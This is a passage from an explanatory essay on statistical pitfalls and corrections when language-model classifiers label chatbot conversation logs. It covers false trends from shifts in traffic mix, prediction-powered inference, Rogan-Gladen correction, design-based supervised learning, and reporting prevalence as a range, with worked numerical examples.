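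The researchers also measured how often someone could get a wrong result by choosing the model and prompt that produced it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a false one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the first two figures were still close to 70%. These figures measure what a researcher could get by trying dozens of combinations and reporting one, not how often an honest researcher would go wrong.

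The wording of the prompt mattered: the gap in F1 score between a language model's best and worst prompts averaged more than 10 points. Whether a prompt was detailed or included examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that their statistical model could explain. This small share doesn't show that prompts are unimportant, because the statistical model already took each prompt's accuracy into account and explained only 15% of all the variation.

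Better labels usually led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one essay task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was highest for results near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where it approached 70%.

In the reply *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds the main result convincing but questions how the study counts errors. Card argues that fragile results near p = 0.05 reflect the use of a threshold more than anything about language models. Baumann and colleagues' checks partly support this objection. When the two sets of labels led to different conclusions, the estimated effects were statistically distinguishable in only 58% to 66% of cases. The rest may have been small changes that happened to cross the threshold.

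Card also objects to the hypotheses. About half came from splitting texts by features the researchers chose, such as whether a text contained a certain word. That word could influence the model's label directly, which would make false differences more common than in a typical study. Card would have preferred more random splits, where the true difference is known to be zero on average. The human labels could also be wrong. The researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also leaves texts that are easier to label than those in real logs.

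So the 31% isn't a general error rate for studies that use language models, and the models in the test are now old. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as models grew. The evidence that labeling errors can create false findings and reverse others is much stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of how often this happens.

The tasks in this test used at most about 10,000 texts each, far fewer than company logs contain. If researchers compared two groups of 500,000 conversations and the classifier flagged about 5% of each, a difference of 0.09 percentage points would be statistically significant. Even if the true rates were equal, a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the groups' false positive rates would be enough to produce a significant difference.

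### False trends when the mix of conversations changes

A fixed classifier prevents jumps caused by a new model or prompt, but it can still produce a trend that isn't real. In the earlier example of two languages, 5% of conversations in each asked for medical advice, but the classifier flagged 5.45% in the first and 7.8% in the second. If the second language grows from 20% of traffic to 50% and nothing else changes, the overall flagged share rises from about 5.9% to 6.6%, even though the true share stays at 5%.

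Before: 0.80 × 5.45% + 0.20 × 7.8% = 5.9%

After: 0.50 × 5.45% + 0.50 × 7.8% = 6.6%

The published share rises by 12%, although people in both languages ask for medical advice as often as before. The same change in traffic could hide a real decline. If the true share fell from 5% to about 4.1% in both languages, the classifier would still flag 5.9% after the change.

Plotting each language separately would expose the false rise, because both lines would be flat. Researchers can also recalculate the total with each language's share of traffic held at its starting level. Both methods work only if the logs record the groups whose error rates differ.

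Conversation length can cause a similar problem. Suppose a classifier reads one message at a time, wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and a single flag is enough to count the whole conversation. If conversations grow from 10 messages to 20, the share with a false flag rises from about 1% to 2%. If the trait is rare, it could appear to have become twice as common.

Shared errors can also make two trends appear related. In the example of loneliness and flattery, suppose role-play grows from 5% of conversations to 10%. The classifier's figure for each trait would rise from 14.5% to 19%, so loneliness and flattery would appear to grow together. But the true share of each would fall from 9.5% to 9%, because role-play would replace some of the conversations in which the traits occur.

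Following the same users over time rules out changes in who uses the chatbot as the cause of a trend, but not changes in how those users write. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a 13.7-point rise in expressive conversations among the same users. If their classifier's error rates stayed constant, the real rise was larger. But the classifier often labeled requests with personal details as expressive, so if users began adding more of these details to ordinary requests, some of the measured rise is additional false positives. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to label early and late conversations from the same users without knowing which were which.

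## Correcting estimates with a small set of human labels

If people can label a random sample of the logs under study, researchers can correct a percentage without estimating sensitivity and specificity first. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the classifier's rate in the full corpus and add the average difference between human and classifier labels in the validation sample:

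estimate = classifier's rate in the corpus + (human rate in the sample − classifier's rate in the sample)

Survey statisticians already knew this calculation as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other quantities, and their confidence intervals stay valid however inaccurate the classifier is.

### A worked percentage

In an invented corpus of a million conversations, a classifier flags 12%. People then label a random 1,000 without seeing its answers.

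| | People flag | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| Classifier does not flag | 15 | 870 | 885 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The estimate is 12.0% + (9.0% − 11.5%) = 9.5%. To find its standard error, researchers score each conversation −1 for a false positive, +1 for a false negative and 0 otherwise. The variance of these scores is 0.040 + 0.015 − 0.025², or about 0.0544, so the standard error is:

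√(0.0544 / 1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0074

That is 0.74 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the human labels alone. People would have to label about 1,500 conversations to get the same precision without the classifier.

The gain is modest because the classifier and the people disagree on 55 of the 1,000 conversations, a lot for a trait that only 90 of them have. Labeling more of the corpus by machine would barely help, since the million conversations already labeled contribute only about 0.03 points of uncertainty. Reducing the disagreements would help more. With 1.0% false positives and 0.5% false negatives, the standard error would be 0.39 points, about the same as with 5,400 human labels.

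The method can also do worse than ignoring the classifier. If a trait appears in 1% of conversations and the classifier mislabels 2%, the standard error is about 0.45 points, compared with 0.31 for human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the classifier's contribution by a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (classifier's rate in the corpus − classifier's rate in the sample)

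A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the classifier. In the worked example, the best weight is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 9.3% with a standard error of 0.64 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that using the classifier reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human labels that the classifier's labels explain. Here R² is 0.50, so 500 human labels plus the classifier give about the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone.

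Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that the claim in *PPI++* that its intervals are always better than those from human labels alone holds only for large samples, because researchers have to estimate the weight from the same scarce labels. For data that follow a bell curve, the method improves on n human labels alone only if the correlation between human and machine labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 102. The correlation in the worked example is 0.71, well above the threshold. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual version tends to give intervals that are too narrow. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the human labels in half, estimating the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

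### Compared with correcting for sensitivity and specificity

The Rogan-Gladen estimator can use the same 1,000 conversations.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Human labels alone for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 9.0% | 0.90 points | 1,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.6% | 0.91 points | about 980 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.5% | 0.74 points | about 1,500 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 9.3% | 0.64 points | about 2,000 |

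This ranking holds beyond the example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels the weighted version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* nevertheless recommends Rogan-Gladen, because it still works when the trait is more common in the validation sample than in the corpus, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose half of the validation conversations had the trait. The same classifier would miss the trait in 8.3% of the sample and wrongly flag it in 2.2%, so prediction-powered inference would add 6.1 points and return 18.1%, while Rogan-Gladen would still return 9.6%.

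Researchers often test classifiers on samples whose share of positive cases differs from the full corpus's. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of risky behavior in conversations with AI companions, used test sets with one positive case for every four negative ones. It warns that its classifiers' precision on these sets doesn't apply to the full corpus. The average difference between human and classifier labels (human minus classifier) wouldn't apply either, unless researchers reweighted the sample to match the corpus.

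The Rogan-Gladen correction makes estimates less precise. The formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity beats the same number of human labels only if the true prevalence is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven models tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark. Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when the trait is uncommon and the sample is drawn at random from the logs.

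### Regressions and comparisons between groups

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for regressions in which the label is the outcome, such as whether distress varies with a user's age or device. It has four steps:

1. Select conversations for human labeling at random, and record each conversation's probability of selection, π.
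2. Train a statistical model to predict the human label from the classifier's label and other known facts. Each conversation's prediction comes from a model trained on other conversations.
3. Give every conversation a corrected value. If nobody labeled it, this is the prediction. If somebody did, it is prediction + (human label − prediction) / π.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

Corrected values can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, so they are useless for judging any single conversation, but they are correct on average. Suppose the prediction is 0.3 and π is 0.1. A conversation with the trait gets 7.3 if a person labels it and 0.3 otherwise, so its average over repeated random selections is 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1, the correct value. A conversation without the trait gets −2.7 if a person labels it and 0.3 otherwise, which averages to 0. The average is correct however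 bad the prediction is, so errors that differ between groups don't bias the regression in large samples.

Economists have a simpler version for linear regression. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, run the regression on the classifier's labels, run it again on the classifier's errors in the validation sample, and subtract the second result from the first. Suppose the classifier flags 14% of desktop conversations and 10% of mobile ones, but overstates the desktop share by 3 points and the mobile share by 1. The measured difference is 4 points and the difference in errors is 2, so the corrected difference is 2 points.

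Ludwig and colleagues also had five GPT models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts each. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship between those labels and stock returns depended on the model and prompt. After correction, every combination of model and prompt estimates the same quantity, so researchers have much less to gain by searching for one that gives the result they want.

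Each group in a comparison needs its own human labels. In a test on biology questions, Fiedler compared the accuracy of two language models and corrected both scores with one shared set of error rates. The corrected difference was negative with high confidence, although the true difference was positive, because the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Fiedler recommends checking whether Youden's J differs between the groups before applying the same error rates to both.

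**Gains and failures.** In tests by Egami and colleagues on US congressional bills, design-based supervised learning had 14% less error than human labels alone, and 31% less when the language model's prompt included five examples. They also estimated how common each label was in 17 other datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On a misinformation task, the language model was 78% accurate, but its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points and almost none of its 95% intervals contained the true value. The correction removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was 57% accurate, the correction had a typical error of 4.9 points, barely below the 5.0 for human labels alone.

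Ludwig and colleagues report better results on congressional bills. With 250 human labels for 5,000 bills, the corrected regressions were always more precise on average than regressions on the human labels alone, and their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, tested more varied texts and found a less consistent pattern. Across four datasets and four models, design-based supervised learning usually had lower error than prediction-powered inference and the other approaches tested. But on one misinformation dataset it did worse than human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The methods were also unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. The regressions estimated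 five coefficients, which is harder than estimating a single percentage, so 200 is a sensible minimum for regressions rather than a general rule. For a rare trait, even 200 random conversations may contain only one or two cases.

### Choosing which conversations people read

In a simple random sample, most of the conversations people label are easy ones. In the worked example, people would read 885 unflagged conversations to find 15 missed cases. Researchers can instead oversample flagged conversations and weight the results. If a third of the 1,000 labeled conversations came from the flagged group instead of about an eighth, and the error rates stayed the same, the standard error would fall from 0.64 to 0.54 percentage points. Each flagged conversation in the sample would then represent about 360 in the corpus, and each unflagged one about 1,320. Without these weights, the prevalence estimated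 from the human labels would be 23% instead of 9.3%.

Every conversation needs some chance of being selected for human labeling, or the sample can't reveal cases the model missed. Researchers also have to record the selection probabilities when they draw the sample. If staff pick interesting conversations by hand, those probabilities are unknown and nobody can calculate the correct weights later.

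Uncertain cases are also worth oversampling, because human labels change the estimate most where the classifier is often wrong. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a language model's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label. With 500 human labels, this was equivalent to having at least 30% more labels on each of five tasks, and over 300% more on one. On two tasks about politeness, adding model labels without this targeting did worse than using human labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only the most likely label, can also affect precision. If only the most likely label is kept, a conversation with a 55% chance of being about work counts the same as one with a 99% chance.

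Researchers should use different conversations to write the prompt and to correct the results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method is valid only if the predictions don't depend on the data used for the correction. If researchers revise a prompt until it fits the validation sample, the model will make fewer mistakes there than in the rest of the corpus, and the correction will be too small. Ludwig and colleagues, however, suggest using the validation sample both to choose a prompt and to correct the estimate. This probably does little harm when there are only a few prompts to choose from, but two separate samples are safer.

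People can review real logs even on a sensitive subject. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians read a random 600 of 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot, looking for suicidal thoughts and self-injury without seeing the automated labels. The study used the rule of three to put an upper limit on missed risk, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. That limit doesn't cover users who hadn't consented to the research.

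### What the corrections assume

| Method | What it assumes about the validation sample |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | It is a random sample of the corpus, or has known weights |
| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the corpus |
| Prediction-powered inference | The average human-minus-classifier difference is the same as in the corpus |
| Design-based supervised learning | Every conversation in the corpus had a known chance of selection above zero |

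A random sample from the real corpus meets the conditions in all four rows, apart from chance variation. A sample from last year's logs may meet none of them, so a regularly updated statistic needs new human labels for each period. Public or donated conversations may also meet none of the conditions.

All four methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If labelers call every sad short story a sign of distress, the correction will move the estimate toward that mistake. In simulations with fallible labelers, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, found that when they treated the labels as correct, a regression slope with a true value of 1 came out at least 0.4 too low, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value. Taking a majority vote didn't fix this because the labelers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

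Percentages were affected much less in the same simulations. They were off by less than one point on average, probably because false positives and false negatives among the human labels nearly canceled out. The intervals were still too narrow, and in the hardest setting they contained the true value only about half the time.

Chew and Williams propose having an expert label a random subset of the cases that other people have already labeled. Cases on which those people disagree are more likely to be selected, but the subset must also include some on which they agree, to catch shared mistakes. Using the expert's labels to correct the other human labels reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, except when the other labels contained little useful information. The result is only as good as the expert's judgment, and for traits on which careful readers disagree,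 it describes one labeling rule rather than an objective fact.

### A range when nobody can read the logs

If privacy rules prevent people from checking the real conversations, researchers can calculate the prevalence for every plausible combination of sensitivity and specificity. They can base the plausible values on checks of substitute conversations, then widen the ranges because the private logs may be harder to label. For example, if the classifier flags 12% of conversations, and the researchers judge that its sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and its specificity between 94% and 98%, the estimated prevalence ranges from about 7% to 15%.

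| | Specificity 94% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 70% | 9.4% | 14.7% |
| Sensitivity 90% | 7.1% | 11.4% |

The lowest value comes from the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity:

(0.12 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.94 − 1) ≈ 0.071

The researchers can then report that the true share is between about 7% and 15% if the classifier's error rates are within the stated limits. This isn't a 95% interval, because no one has assigned a probability to the error rates falling within those limits. Better evidence about specificity would narrow the range most. The four-point uncertainty about specificity moves the estimate by 4 to 5 points, while the twenty-point uncertainty about sensitivity moves it by only 2 to 3.

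*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that grade other models' answers, by placing limits on the grader's error rates during estimation.

### Whether every estimate needs correction

Leaving estimates uncorrected can lead readers to trust them too much, even when correction would not reduce the error. On an emotion task with 70% accuracy, Egami and colleagues found that the uncorrected percentages had a typical error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 after correction and 3.7 for 100 human labels alone. However, only 67% of the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value. The result therefore only partly supports skipping correction on the grounds that 70% accuracy may be enough for some lower-stakes or aggregate analyses, a view Egami and colleagues cite from Ziems and colleagues.

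A correction removes bias but adds chance error from the small human sample. In the worked example, the uncorrected 12% is about 2.5 points too high. With 50 human labels, the unweighted correction would have a standard error of 3.3 points, so the uncorrected figure would usually be closer to the truth. The correction gives a smaller typical error only with more than about 87 labels. This is a reason to collect more human labels, since without any, researchers couldn't tell whether the bias was 2.5 points or 10.

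Ludwig and colleagues take the stricter view that using language model labels to estimate a relationship always requires a validation sample. They prove that uncorrected labels are safe for every possible analysis only if they match the human measurement exactly. A single conclusion can hold with imperfect labels. Suppose the classifier flags 12% of conversations in one group and 20% in another, and its error rates can differ between the groups anywhere within the limits above. The true shares would be 7.1% to 14.7% in the first group and 16.7% to 26.5% in the second. The second share is higher in every case, so the uncorrected labels are enough to establish the direction of the difference, but its size still needs correction because it could be anything from 2 to 19 points. If the classifier flagged 15% in the second group instead of 20%, the ranges would overlap and the direction would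 be uncertain too.

So uncorrected labels can support a claim that one share is much larger than another only if there is evidence that limits how far the error rates could differ. A published percentage needs either a correction or a range. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treated their share of expressive conversations as an upper bound. They could also have used their human labels to publish a corrected figure, which would have been less than half as large. With so few labels, its margin of error would have been wide, but readers could have seen how far below the upper bound the true share probably is.
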